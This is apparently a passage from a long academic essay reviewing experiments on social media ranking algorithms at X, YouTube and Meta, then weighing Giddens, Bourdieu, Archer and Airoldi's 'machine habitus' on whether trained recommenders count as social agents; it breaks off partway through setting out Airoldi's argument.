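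The ranked tweets expressed more animosity towards the reader's political opponents than the newest-first tweets did, by 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation here is the typical spread among the newest-first tweets). They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets alone. Readers felt worse about their opponents after seeing the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. GPT-4 labelled the same tweets with qualitatively similar results, which makes it less likely that the participants' own politics produced the pattern.

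Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. People liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall than the newest-first ones (0.06), but liked the ranked political tweets less (−0.18), so the ranking was not simply giving people the politics they wanted. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by what each person said they wanted, anger and animosity fell. But nearly all of the fall in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so people do want some of the hostility.

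Both lists came from the same person at the same moment, which rules out most other explanations, such as a sudden news event. But the study compared different tweets, rather than an angry and a calm version of one tweet, so it falls short of an attribute swap. Milli and colleagues would have got the same result if Twitter's model promoted whatever was popular and popular tweets tended to be angry. The feed would look the same to a reader either way, but an engineer who wants to remove the tendency needs to know which explanation is right. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) associates highly toxic tweets with greater algorithmic reach in two datasets, but it is observational and also leaves open whether the model responds to toxicity itself or to something correlated with it.

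The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the audit covered each feed at only one moment. The newest-first list is also an imperfect baseline. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors may learn to write what it promotes, so the ranking partly shapes the newest-first list too. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials suit outcomes that occur separately in each person, but are badly suited to outcomes of a whole society, such as polarisation.

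### Automated accounts on YouTube

Critics have long claimed that YouTube leads viewers towards ever more extreme videos, and earlier studies of this claim seemed to conflict. Some researchers had bots or people follow YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules and found that the recommendations were politically biased, while others tracked real viewers for months and found that, on average, they didn't watch more radical videos over time. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that neither method isolates the recommender's contribution, because a viewer who gets biased recommendations might have picked something more biased without them.

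They gave four automated accounts the first 60 videos from a real person's viewing history, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three let YouTube choose. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar's first 30, and the last took a random video from the homepage's first 15. Each video got a score for its channel's political leaning, and the researchers computed

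$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{person}} - y_{\text{recommender}}$$

where the $y$'s are the leanings of what the two kinds of account watched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0 is the political centre, the person's own videos average 0.20 to the right and the recommended ones average 0.12. An audit that recorded only recommendations would report a lean to the right. The comparison shows that the recommender pulled this viewer 0.08 towards the centre.

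The main experiment used the viewing histories of 125 people, of which 32 were centrist and 93 leaned heavily on far-right news. Following the recommender made little difference for the centrist histories. For the far-right ones it led to less partisan viewing, and the reduction was larger for more partisan histories. A further experiment on far-left histories gave similar results.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a viewer's habits do. An account watched 30 far-right videos, then switched to videos from a centrist's history. Within about 30 more videos, its sidebar looked like a centrist's, though a small share of far-right videos remained on the homepage even after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. YouTube's recommender of early 2023 therefore had a strong disposition to match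 recent viewing and no general disposition to push viewers towards the extremes.

The "preference" in the formula may partly reflect YouTube's earlier influence. The accounts copied the histories of real people who were using YouTube and presumably picked some of those videos from its recommendations. If a year of recommendations had moved someone to the right, the method would count the result as her own taste. It separates the current effect of YouTube's recommendations from the viewer's current choices, but it can't detect an earlier shift in her preferences.

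The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and used only desktop histories. They restrict their conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and, by its own account, cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 per cent. Nobody outside YouTube can rebuild the earlier version, so the early critics may have been right about the system they used.

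### Turning X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, reports the newest large experiment on X's feed, with data from the summer of 2023. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay for about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed, randomly assigned. Because 76 per cent had used the ranked feed before the experiment and the rest had not, the researchers could measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off separately.

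Among people who had used the newest-first feed, turning on the ranking raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also shifted their answers about policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 on an index combining these questions. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Party identification and hostility between the parties didn't change measurably. When people used to the ranked feed turned it off, their political answers didn't change measurably either.

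Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. People who turned the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists, and the share of posts from conservative accounts in their newest-first feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through it, so turning it off can show no effect even if the ranking influenced them earlier. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because people who had chosen the newest-first feed before the study may differ from the majority in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

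The contents of the two feeds are better evidence of dispositions than the participants' opinions, which depend on the readers as well as the feed. A browser extension captured the first 100 posts under each setting for the several hundred participants who ran it. Conservative posts were 19.9 per cent more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3.1 per cent more likely. Posts by political activists appeared 27.4 per cent more often, and posts by news organisations 58.1 per cent less often. Both Democrats and non-Democrats saw a higher conservative share among their political posts when the ranking was on, which suggests that the conservative lean was fairly robust across users.

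Gauthier and colleagues also mention an independent experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down in X's feed. The new order changed how people felt about the opposing party. This is evidence that the position of posts affects readers, but it doesn't show how X itself orders posts, because the researchers set the order.

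### The Meta experiments and the emergency changes

The best-known result against strong political effects comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, moved randomly chosen users to a newest-first feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, report that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes didn't change detectably over the three months.

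Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower on Facebook's ranked feed than on its newest-first feed, which suggested that the ranking protected users against misinformation. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to make unreliable news less visible. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during the period when the changes may have been in force.

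A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could account for about half of the reported gap. If the untrustworthy share on the newest-first feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is about 59. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent, its ordinary level would have been about 78, and the ranking would have reduced untrustworthy content by 22 per cent in normal times. The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment began about six weeks before election day. It could also be larger, since Bagchi and colleagues think a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the changes' effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, one by users' records of spreading misinformation and the other by ratings of news outlets.

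Guess and colleagues answered the criticism in an online letter to *Science*, published alongside it, according to Courthouse News. They had already warned in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Malhotra, a co-author, likewise says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that the research applies only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. The warning limits how far anyone should generalise, but it doesn't disclose that the company altered the comparison feed partway through the study. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the change publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed it widely.

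*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* goes further and says that the omission raises fundamental questions about the reliability of the data. That seems too strong a criticism of the comparison itself, because Meta's changes don't undo the random assignment. The measured difference is still good evidence about the ranking that ran during those months, though much weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking at other times.

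A later paper using the same 2020 data, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports that average users saw little from untrustworthy sources, because exposure was highly concentrated. An experiment that cut this exposure by about 70 per cent had no measurable effect on attitudes. The ranking could still have a disposition, because a feed can reliably raise or lower a kind of post whether or not the posts change anyone's mind.

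### Across platforms, countries and redesigns

A tendency found in one feed during one season may result from a setting that someone has since changed. The table compares these studies' findings on ranked feeds from different services and times.

| Tendency of the ranked feed | Where researchers found it | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| More use or engagement | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 (Guess and colleagues); X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | On X, the drop when people turned ranking off was not significant |
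| More hostile or uncivil posts | Facebook, 2020 (Guess and colleagues); Twitter, 2023 (Milli and colleagues) | American users only; different measures |
| More reach for the political right | Twitter, 2020, in six countries (Huszár and colleagues); X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | No significant gap in Germany or between individual politicians |
| Less untrustworthy content | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 (Guess and colleagues) | Emergency changes at Facebook during the study (Bagchi and colleagues) |
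| Fewer posts from news organisations | X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | One platform and one version |

The tendency to increase use is the most likely to be general, and it is almost a description of what the engineers built. A model that predicts likes and replies and weights both positively should favour posts that people react to, and retraining on the same objective should preserve this. The finding also recurs across companies.

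An engagement-trained ranking favours hostile posts indirectly, if they attract the reactions that the company rewards. The evidence from Facebook and Twitter suggests that among Americans they often do. The tendency therefore depends partly on the users. It could be weaker in a country where people ignore political insults, and a company can counteract it with different weights or a filter. Of the experiments described here, only the one by Huszár and colleagues covered several countries, and it didn't measure hostility.

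The lean to the right looks more like a property of one platform. It appeared at Twitter in 2020 and again at X in 2023, after a change of owner, so it may have persisted through years of retraining. But the earlier study measured the reach of parties and the later one the share of posts with a conservative message, so the results agree only in direction. Engagement training doesn't require such a lean, which could come from the posts that happened to attract reactions on that service. The YouTube experiment can't show whether other services share it, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with viewers' own histories rather than with a newest-first list.

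Recommenders' effects on news and misinformation depend most clearly on the version of the algorithm. The best example is Meta's emergency measures, which changed how the feed treated unreliable news within weeks and which the company later withdrew. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) also attributes a longer decline in news on Facebook to redesign.

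Munger concludes from such changes, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, that one-off field experiments online produce knowledge that decays too quickly because the thing they study changes too quickly. This is a serious problem for effect sizes. Milli and colleagues ran their audit of X in 2023, and by August 2026 X had cut the weight of a predicted reply relative to a predicted like and replaced the model. The tendency to promote hostile tweets may have weakened if it depended mainly on predicted replies, but may not have if it depended on other predicted reactions. Repeating the audit on the present feed would show whether the tendency has lasted, but not which change was responsible for any difference. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major ranking changes consistently, which would at least let researchers match each result to the version that produced it.

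## Structure and agency in social theory

The audits found tendencies in what feeds show people, but a tendency alone doesn't make a feed an agent. Sociologists who ask whether a recommender is an agent usually start from theories about people. These theories address the problem of structure and agency, which is how far social arrangements, rather than people themselves, explain what people do.

Suppose Leah, who is 17, has good enough grades for a famous university in another city. Nobody in her family has been to university, and she applies only to the college in her town. Over the past few years, 40 pupils at her school have had grades like hers, and 6 applied to the famous university. At a fee-paying school nearby, 34 out of 40 pupils with similar grades did.

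A structural explanation would include fees, the parents' education and the advice each school gives. It predicts well, since someone who knew only which school a pupil attended could guess correctly for 68 of the 80. But it doesn't explain why six of Leah's schoolmates applied. An explanation by agency would include Leah's reasons, such as keeping her weekend job and staying near her younger brother. These explain her application, but not why such reasons were common at her school and rare at the other.

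The founders of sociology were divided in a similar way. Calhoun (2011), in *Pierre Bourdieu*, contrasts Durkheim, who treated social facts as external and coercive, with Mead, who studied how people build social relations by acting and communicating. Anthony Giddens, Pierre Bourdieu and Margaret Archer each tried to account for both structure and agency, and their theories have very different implications for machines.

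### Giddens: structure as medium and outcome

In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens (1984) defines structure as the rules and resources that people use when they act. He rejects the idea, often held, that structure is like the girders of a building, which stand outside us and limit where we can go. A woman who speaks English relies on rules of grammar, which let her say things she otherwise couldn't. By speaking, she also helps keep those rules in use, although that isn't why she speaks. Structure is therefore both the medium and the outcome of what people do, and it enables as well as constrains.

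Leah's application relies on rules about grades and deadlines, and on resources such as a teacher's time. Once she is at the local college, next year's pupils will know one more person there and still nobody at the famous university, so she has helped to continue the pattern without meaning to. Giddens illustrates such effects with two kinds of coin scattered over a chessboard. Each coin moves until at least half of its neighbours are the same kind. The board ends up extremely segregated, even if the people the coins represent only wanted to avoid being in a minority.

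Giddens ties agency to what people are capable of doing, whether or not they intend it. If a prankster balances a cup so that it will probably spill when lifted, the person who lifts it spills the coffee, even though the prankster intended the spill and helped to bring it about. For Giddens, an agent is someone who could "have acted differently", and action depends on the capability to "make a difference" to a course of events. He holds that people with no acceptable options still act, whereas someone who blinks because something moved close to her eye only reacts.

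He also limits which consequences of an act count as the agent's doing. A woman switches on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler, who runs away, meets a policeman and spends a year in prison. She turned on the light, and probably alerted the prowler, but she didn't imprison him, because that depended on too many other events.

Giddens argues that agents keep track of their own conduct and its setting, and expect other people to do the same. He calls this reflexive monitoring. Agents can usually explain what they are doing if someone asks. He also calls them "knowledgeable", though most of their knowledge is practical. Leah knows how to speak to a head teacher and how to speak to a friend, but she might struggle to state the rules she follows.

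### Bourdieu: habitus, field and capital

Bourdieu explains practice, meaning what people regularly do, as the joint result of capital, field and habitus. *Capital* is a person's resources, including education and useful connections as well as money. A *field* is an arena with its own values, hierarchy and struggles, such as higher education, where universities compete for prestige and applicants compete for places. *Habitus* is the lasting dispositions that a person brings to the field. If Leah had an aunt who taught at the famous university, she would have more capital and might apply there, even with the same habitus. If universities began to admit pupils by lottery, the field would change, and she might choose differently even with the same habitus and capital.

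*Structures and the Habitus* (Bourdieu, 2013), a chapter published in English in 1977, defines habitus as "systems of durable, transposable dispositions, structured structures predisposed to function as structuring structures". Each of the four adjectives has a fairly definite meaning.

The dispositions are *durable* because they outlast the conditions that produced them. Early experience has more weight than later experience, so Leah may still feel that the famous university is for other people even after it starts offering generous grants. Bourdieu calls this lag *hysteresis*. The dispositions are *transposable* because they carry over from one part of life to another. If Leah assumes that grand institutions aren't meant for her, she may also avoid smart restaurants and hesitate to question a doctor.

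A habitus is *structured* because social conditions formed it. Pupils who grow up in similar conditions acquire similar dispositions, so they can make similar choices without consulting each other. The habitus is also *structuring* because it organises what they notice and do. Leah hardly looks at the famous university's prospectus and sees the local college as the natural next step. Choices like hers help to preserve the conditions in which younger children grow up.

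Bourdieu thinks people's hopes often match their real chances closely because they learn not to want what is out of reach. Leah, for example, never puts the famous university on her list. An agent in the computing sense would list every university and multiply the chance of admission by the value of a place. Bourdieu doesn't think that people like Leah make this calculation, though an observer could easily mistake her choice for the result of one.

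Bourdieu is equally opposed to treating people as mechanisms that give a fixed response to each stimulus. A habitus lets someone improvise in an unfamiliar situation, such as a first interview, in a manner typical of her background. Akram and Hogan (2015), in *On reflexivity and the conduct of the self in everyday life*, quote his remark, "I said habitus so as not to say habit".

Unlike fragility, these dispositions are defined partly by their history in Bourdieu's account. An exact duplicate of Leah, created this morning, would have all her dispositions in the philosophers' sense. But no upbringing would have formed them, so on a strict reading of Bourdieu's definition the duplicate would have no habitus.

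### Archer: deliberation and the case against habitus

Archer argues that structure and agency must be analysed separately because they affect each other at different times. The fees and entry requirements existed before Leah thought about university, and her decision can only alter what later pupils face. Archer thinks Giddens makes it hard to ask which influenced the other, and when, by treating structure as the medium and outcome of what people are doing.

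People mediate between the two by deliberating. Archer calls this reflexivity, and Akram and Hogan quote her definition: a mental ability, which all normal people regularly exercise, to consider themselves in relation to their social contexts and the reverse. People do this through an "internal conversation" about what they care about most and how to pursue it in their circumstances. Akram and Hogan list Archer's four modes of reflexivity, and Leah's decision could involve any of them. In *communicative* reflexivity, she would need to talk her thoughts over with someone, perhaps her mother, before acting on them. In *autonomous* reflexivity, she would decide alone and apply. In *meta-reflexivity*, she would also examine her own earlier reasoning, and might ask whether she chose the local college out of fear. In *fractured* reflexivity, she would keep going over the question, become more distressed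 and reach no decision.

Archer's objection to habitus is partly historical. In *Routine, reflexivity, and realism*, she argues that habitus began to lose relevance in the late twentieth century, when advanced capitalist democracies went through major structural changes. For example, if the factory that employed Leah's parents has closed, the habits that served them there give her little guidance. Archer doesn't deny that habits exist or that they once explained a great deal. Carrigan (2013) points out that people often misread Archer on this, and quotes her view that habitus works only where society is stable and highly integrated.

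She also objects to the concept itself. According to Akram and Hogan, she thinks Bourdieu's emphasis on knowing *how* to do things leaves his subjects incapable of asking what they are doing, or why. If Leah's habitus determines what she finds thinkable, it is unclear how she could stand back from it and decide that it was misleading her. *Ultimate concerns in late modernity*, which defends a Bourdieusian view, describes this as a charge of erasing creativity and meaningful personal investments.

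Akram and Hogan reply that reflection happens within habitus. People do most things by routine, and couldn't get through a day if they had to think out how to dress, read and greet each other. People begin to reflect when something breaches the routine. Akram and Hogan's examples are deafness and the consciousness-raising of the feminist movement. For Leah, the breach might be a teacher asking why she isn't applying to the famous university. She would then deliberate, but her upbringing would still influence which options came to mind and which of them frightened her. Akram and Hogan add that even after a breach, people often prefer what they know to the risks of change.

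This is a good answer to the claim that habitus makes reflection impossible, but it doesn't show how common reflection is. *Habitus and Reflexivity* argues that people routinely use conscious strategy and calculation, and that Bourdieu's theory needs restructuring to accommodate this. The reply also risks becoming immune to evidence. If six pupils defy expectations after long thought, and habitus is said to produce both their thinking and the other pupils' failure to think about it, then habitus no longer explains the difference between them.

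Carrigan, in *Reframing Margaret Archer's critique of habitus*, suggests that Archer and Bourdieu are closer than they appear. Archer's historical claim can be restated in Bourdieu's terms as a claim that hysteresis has become widespread: rapid change makes past experience a poor guide, so more people have to deliberate. On this reading, they disagree mainly about how fast society is changing. That question is at least partly empirical, but it is hard to test by comparing people's choices. A student might think for weeks and still choose the local college because it is cheaper, which would look the same as habit to an observer.

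### What a non-human agent would need

A short definition of agency taken from Giddens seems to cover machines. In *Computational Authority in Platform Society*, Airoldi (2023) quotes Giddens's phrase about making a difference as a definition of agency, and argues that machine learning systems acquire this capability on platforms, where their predictions and classifications affect people. X's ranking meets this condition when it draws Marta into a quarrel.

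But a snowstorm that closes Leah's school on the day of the deadline also makes a difference. In the sentence Airoldi quotes, Giddens writes that action *depends on* the capability to make a difference, so that capability is necessary but may not be sufficient. Airoldi's reading has some support elsewhere in the book, where Giddens says that agency refers to doing and that an agent can deploy a range of causal powers. But he also requires that the agent could have acted differently. A ranking model with fixed parameters would have given other probabilities if Marta's history had been different. If that is all the requirement means, the model meets it, but so does a thermostat. If it means that the model could have done otherwise with the same inputs and parameters, X's model does not meet it, though many philosophers would say that people don't either.

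Giddens's fuller account of knowledgeable actors is much harder for a recommender to satisfy, though a machine might meet one standard he sets. Borrowing an example from Wittgenstein, he says that understanding a series of numbers just means being able to continue it correctly, even if one can't state the formula. A trained model can often do that. But he also writes that the "coded programmes" found in nature are distant from the cognitive skills of human agents. He was probably thinking of genes, but the remark seems to apply to software too.

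A recommender also monitors its users but does not monitor its own conduct in Giddens's sense. At Twitter, people, not the recommender, used the results of the newest-first experiment to change the ranking. Giddens distinguishes causal loops, in which unintended effects recreate the conditions that produced them, from deliberate attempts by well-placed actors to regulate a whole system. A feed's feedback loop looks like a causal loop, and Meta's emergency changes before the 2020 election look like deliberate regulation. In his theory, the recommender would therefore most naturally count as a resource through which people at the company exercise power.

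Archer's theory is even more demanding, because it requires an agent to have an inner conversation about its own concerns and social position. By that definition, a model that outputs the probability of a like isn't an agent, however much it influences people. It could still matter a great deal as part of the circumstances that users face and deliberate about. Some chatbots write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the text resembles an inner conversation. To meet Archer's definition, though, the chatbot would need concerns of its own and would have to be considering itself in relation to its circumstances.

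Bourdieu's theory is the easiest of the three to extend to machine learning systems because it doesn't make practice depend on conscious deliberation. People with a habitus act sensibly without a plan and often can't say why. In the book that Cavalcante Silva reviews in *Machine Habitus*, Airoldi applies the concept to machine learning systems on the grounds that they too acquire cultural dispositions from their surroundings and then affect those surroundings. Cavalcante Silva also raises the familiar complaint that Bourdieu's habitus resembles a print, with little possibility of change over time.

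Under the theory, a non-human agent's dispositions would still have to come from social conditions, last, carry over to new situations and influence the conditions that produced them. A feed that simply lists the newest posts first would not qualify, because nothing in its ordering rule is learned from how people behave. A list of hand-written responses would not qualify either, however long, because Bourdieu denied that practice consists of ready-made reactions. A habitus also motivates people as well as guiding them, by making some things worth wanting, as living near her brother is for Leah. It is much less obvious that anything in a ranking model does this.

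## Machine habitus: trained systems as socialised agents

Massimo Airoldi, a sociologist at the University of Milan, thinks that machine learning systems have a habitus, though he accepts that they aren't conscious and don't understand what they process. His book *Machine Habitus*, as quoted in Rödl's review for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, defines machine habitus as the set of "cultural dispositions and propensities" that a system acquires through "data-driven socialization processes". Airoldi concludes that such systems are social agents, which help to reproduce a society's patterns as people do.

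The idea of machine habitus grew out of a failed plan to map musical tastes from YouTube's related videos, Airoldi recalls in an interview, ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society's *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In 2015, he says, YouTube treated two videos as related if many people watched both in one session. But he had also read that about 70 per cent of views came through related videos, so the recommendations depended on viewing patterns that they had largely produced.

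An example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that, without recommendations, 550 of every 1,000 people who finish a certain song would play song A next and 450 would play song B. The service recommends A, and 700 people take the recommendation. The other 300 split in the same proportions as before, 165 to A and 135 to B, so A gets 865 plays in all. The recommendation increases A's lead from 100 plays to 730, and the system will calculate its next recommendations from the larger lead.

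Airoldi sees an older loop of the same kind between people and society, in which Bourdieu's habitus is the link. He wants an equivalent of habitus for machines.

### Three stages of machine socialisation

Airoldi divides a supervised system's socialisation into three stages. An invented music service can illustrate them. One of its listeners is Leah, the pupil who applied only to her local college.

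Airoldi calls the designers' initial set-up "deus in machina" and compares it to a person's genes. The service's engineers decide that the recommender will predict whether a listener will play a song to the end, and will represent each song and each listener by a short list of numbers. The numbers start out random, so they contain no information about music.

The system is then trained on what Airoldi calls a global data context, here the listening records of everyone on the service. He compares this to primary socialisation, the early learning that a child does at home. Training adjusts the numbers until songs that the same people play have similar lists. Suppose a pop song ends up with (0.1, 0.9) and a string quartet with (0.9, 0.1). Nobody has given the system a definition of a quartet or data on who goes to concerts. But if most quartet listeners had music lessons as children and most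 pop listeners didn't, the numbers separate two social groups as well as two kinds of sound. According to Rödl, Airoldi describes the outcome as "a sort of 'practical reason'" about what is generally relevant.

The system then adapts to the individual user in a local data context, which Airoldi compares to secondary socialisation, the later learning that people do at school or work. Leah mostly plays pop, so her list is (0.2, 0.8). The calculation that X uses to shortlist posts matches her list with each song's, and gives the pop song 0.74 and the quartet 0.26. Then her younger brother takes up the cello, and she plays him some recordings. Her list moves to (0.5, 0.5), and both pieces now score 0.5.

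In the interview, Airoldi's favourite example of a socialised machine is a chatbot that the artists Salvatore Iaconesi and Oriana Persico took round Torpignattara, a disadvantaged and multicultural district of Rome, on a tablet in a pushchair. It learned to converse from the people it met rather than from a large general dataset, so it picked up the speech of that district and not just Italian. A second copy trained in a rich district would have made a good comparison. Airoldi applies the same reasoning to Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist. He thinks the listening data behind it mostly reflect a listener's position in society, although they look personal.

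Whether a system goes through the global stage should depend on whose data it receives. Rödl reports that, in Airoldi's account, unsupervised systems (which look for patterns without known outcomes to match) skip this stage. But a program that sorts all of a service's listeners into groups learns from everyone's records, even though it has no outcomes to predict.

The comparison with secondary socialisation has a different weakness, because adapting to one user changes little of the system. When Leah's list changes, the songs' lists stay the same. In X's feed even less changes, because Marta's latest likes only alter the ranking model's input. Similarly, a shop assistant who reads a regular customer's file before serving her has not been socialised again.

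### When the recommender meets the listener

Airoldi (2022), in *Macchine socializzate e riproduzione tecno-sociale*, describes machines as both socialised and socialising agents. In his book, he sorts their encounters with users along two dimensions. *Cultural alignment* is how well the system's outputs match the user's way of seeing things. *Information asymmetry* is how much more information the system has about the user than the user has about the system. The table applies the resulting four types to Leah.

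| | Recommendations match Leah's taste | Recommendations don't match it |
|---|---|---|
| **High asymmetry** | *Reinforcement*: the service plays more of the pop she already likes, and she doesn't wonder why | *Transformation*: the service slips quartets between the pop songs, and she gradually gets used to them |
| **Low asymmetry** | *Co-production*: she skips and saves songs on purpose to train her playlist | *Disillusionment*: the service keeps offering cello music, and she realises that it has confused her with her brother |

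Information asymmetry depends on how much a service knows about a user and how much the user knows about the service, and these can vary independently. On Leah's first day, the service has no record of her and she doesn't know how it works. After ten years, the service might have a huge record of her, and she might be an engineer who builds recommenders. The asymmetry is low in both cases, but only in the second could she and the system be said to collaborate in any interesting way.

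Airoldi then asks what happens to society when millions of these encounters add up. He distinguishes *symbolic* boundaries, the ways people and content are ranked and grouped in people's minds and in algorithms' outputs, from the *social* boundaries that can result. If Leah thinks of quartets as music for other people, that is a symbolic boundary. It becomes a social one if she later feels out of place among colleagues who all know quartets, and loses a useful contact.

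His four scenarios depend on whether the effect occurs at the level of the user or the whole platform, and on whether it reinforces or transforms existing tastes. Rödl lists them in order of their consequences for the distribution of power, from least to most:

- **Boundary differentiation** reinforces one user's tastes. Leah gets ever more of her kind of pop, and her picture of what she likes becomes more sharply defined.
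- **Boundary fragmentation** moves one user away from familiar tastes. Leah gets quartets and starts to like some of them, so the old line between her music and other people's no longer holds for her.
- **Boundary normalisation** reinforces a widespread view across the platform. If most listeners use folk music as background, the service may file it under "relaxing" for everybody, including the people who dance to it. Cavalcante Silva gives Google's autocomplete as a real example.
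- **Boundary reconfiguration** changes tastes or practices across the platform from above. The company might tell the recommender to predict whole albums played instead of songs, so that musicians everywhere had a reason to make albums again. Cavalcante Silva's example is Instagram's introduction of algorithmic ranking.

The scenarios help separate claims that people often treat as one. In the YouTube experiment, for instance, the recommendations led accounts with far-right histories towards less partisan videos. That would count as fragmentation, whereas critics of "filter bubbles" expected differentiation. But the same recommendation can change category over time. The quartets the service sends Leah in January go against her taste, but if she has come to love them by December, the same quartets reinforce her taste. Airoldi acknowledges this problem and calls the scenarios "static approximations"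 of practices that keep changing.

### How people's and machines' dispositions form each other

Airoldi's scenarios include little about how the user herself learns to deal with the system. Fourcade and Johns (2020), in *Loops, ladders and links*, address this by comparing human social learning with machine learning on social media. They find that both have two features, which they call data hunger and meaning accretion.

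*Data hunger* is the need for a continuous supply of varied input. A recommender needs many listening records to predict new cases well, much as a child needs varied company to become socially versatile. Platforms therefore encourage people to respond more and volunteer more data. Fourcade and Johns argue that people in turn acquire a disposition to search. They come to feel they must do their own research on everything from vaccines to cooking, and they begin to look for themselves in the data, for example by treating a walk as a way to add to their step count.

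*Meaning accretion* is the gradual build-up of experience. If Leah has played ten pieces, one cello recording is a tenth of her history, but if she has played five thousand, it is 0.02 per cent. Fourcade and Johns conclude that machine learning gives much more weight to past experience than to a single new event. They see something similar in people, whose first impressions of someone influence how they interpret what they learn later.

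The two kinds of learning then affect each other through ranking and grouping. Snapchat has ranked people's friendships by how often they interact, which gives them a reason to interact more. Recommenders also group similar users, and predictable users are easier to group. One heavy user of social media told Fourcade and Johns that people want to mimic those who are "worthy of your likes". On the music service, Leah might stop playing her brother's cello pieces on her own account to keep her recommendations tidy. Her listening record would then look more like a typical pop fan's, partly because she had learned to shape it.

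Fourcade and Johns support these claims mostly with examples, which don't show how common or lasting the changes are. The experiment on X's feed provides some firmer evidence, since turning the ranking on changed which accounts people followed. Fourcade and Johns also give examples of machine learning that works against existing habits. For example, the Chinese app WeChat has had features that connected random users, and people reported talking to strangers through the app in ways they normally wouldn't.

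Fourcade and Johns refer to the dispositions of machines in their article's opening summary, but their argument doesn't depend on Airoldi's conclusion that a trained system is itself an agent. They use "machine learning" to include the poorly paid workers who label, rate and remove content. Their evidence that people and machine learning shape each other is therefore compatible with several views about who or what has agency.

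### Machines that produce habitus in people

*Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality* (Romele and Rodighiero, 2020) describes learning algorithms as "habitus machines", which produce and reproduce habitus in the people who use them. An algorithm could do this without having a habitus itself.

They call the result "personalization without personality", using "personality" in the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's sense of whatever gives a person's development its coherence and style. A recommender, they argue, breaks people up into tastes and tendencies and then regroups these into clusters. Suppose Owen and Leah have listened to the same tracks. He chose the cello music because he hopes to become a cellist, and she put it on for her brother. The service gives them the same recommendations because its data doesn't include their reasons for listening. With more data, such as searches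 for sheet music, the system might put Owen in another cluster. But it would still be sorting him with people who behave similarly, without using his own account of himself.

Romele and Rodighiero's main example is the dating app Tinder, which used to give each user a desirability score, modelled on the ratings of chess players, and match people with similar scores. They compare this to Bourdieu's idea that people learn to want what their position lets them have. But showing people only profiles with scores like their own limits whom they can meet, which doesn't show that they stop wanting anyone else. A researcher could test this by showing long-term users a random set of profiles and seeing whether they had come to prefer people with scores like their own. Tinder has since said that it no longer relies on the score.

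Romele and Rodighiero also offer what they call a "visual proof". Bourdieu used correspondence analysis, a statistical method that turns a large table of survey answers into a map on which tastes lie close together if the same people share them. Romele and Rodighiero compare one of his maps with pictures from modern machine learning and with network diagrams inspired by his rival Bruno Latour. The network diagrams are full of lines between points, while Bourdieu's map and the machine learning pictures have none. This is weak proof, because anyone could delete the lines from the network diagrams or add lines to the other images.

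The mathematical resemblance is better evidence. Correspondence analysis and the machine learning methods both reduce many measurements to a few, as the music service does when it gives the quartet the numbers 0.9 and 0.1. A trained recommender can therefore contain a map of taste much like the one Bourdieu drew of France. But it is hard to infer agency from such a map, because Bourdieu's diagram had the same kind of content and was not an agent.

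A later book, *Digital habitus*, extends the thesis from algorithms to people's beliefs about them, arguing that the machines' effectiveness also depends on our hopes and fears about what they can do. If Leah is convinced that the service understands her, she may play an unfamiliar song four times instead of once and end up liking it, in which case the recommendation succeeds partly because she trusted it.

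### Whether a trained model has a habitus

Airoldi's case for calling trained systems social agents amounts to the following argument:

1. A habitus is a set of socially acquired dispositions that generate what its bearer does.
2. Trained models acquire such dispositions from social data and produce their outputs from them.
3. Whatever acts from a habitus is a social agent.
4. Trained models are therefore social agents.

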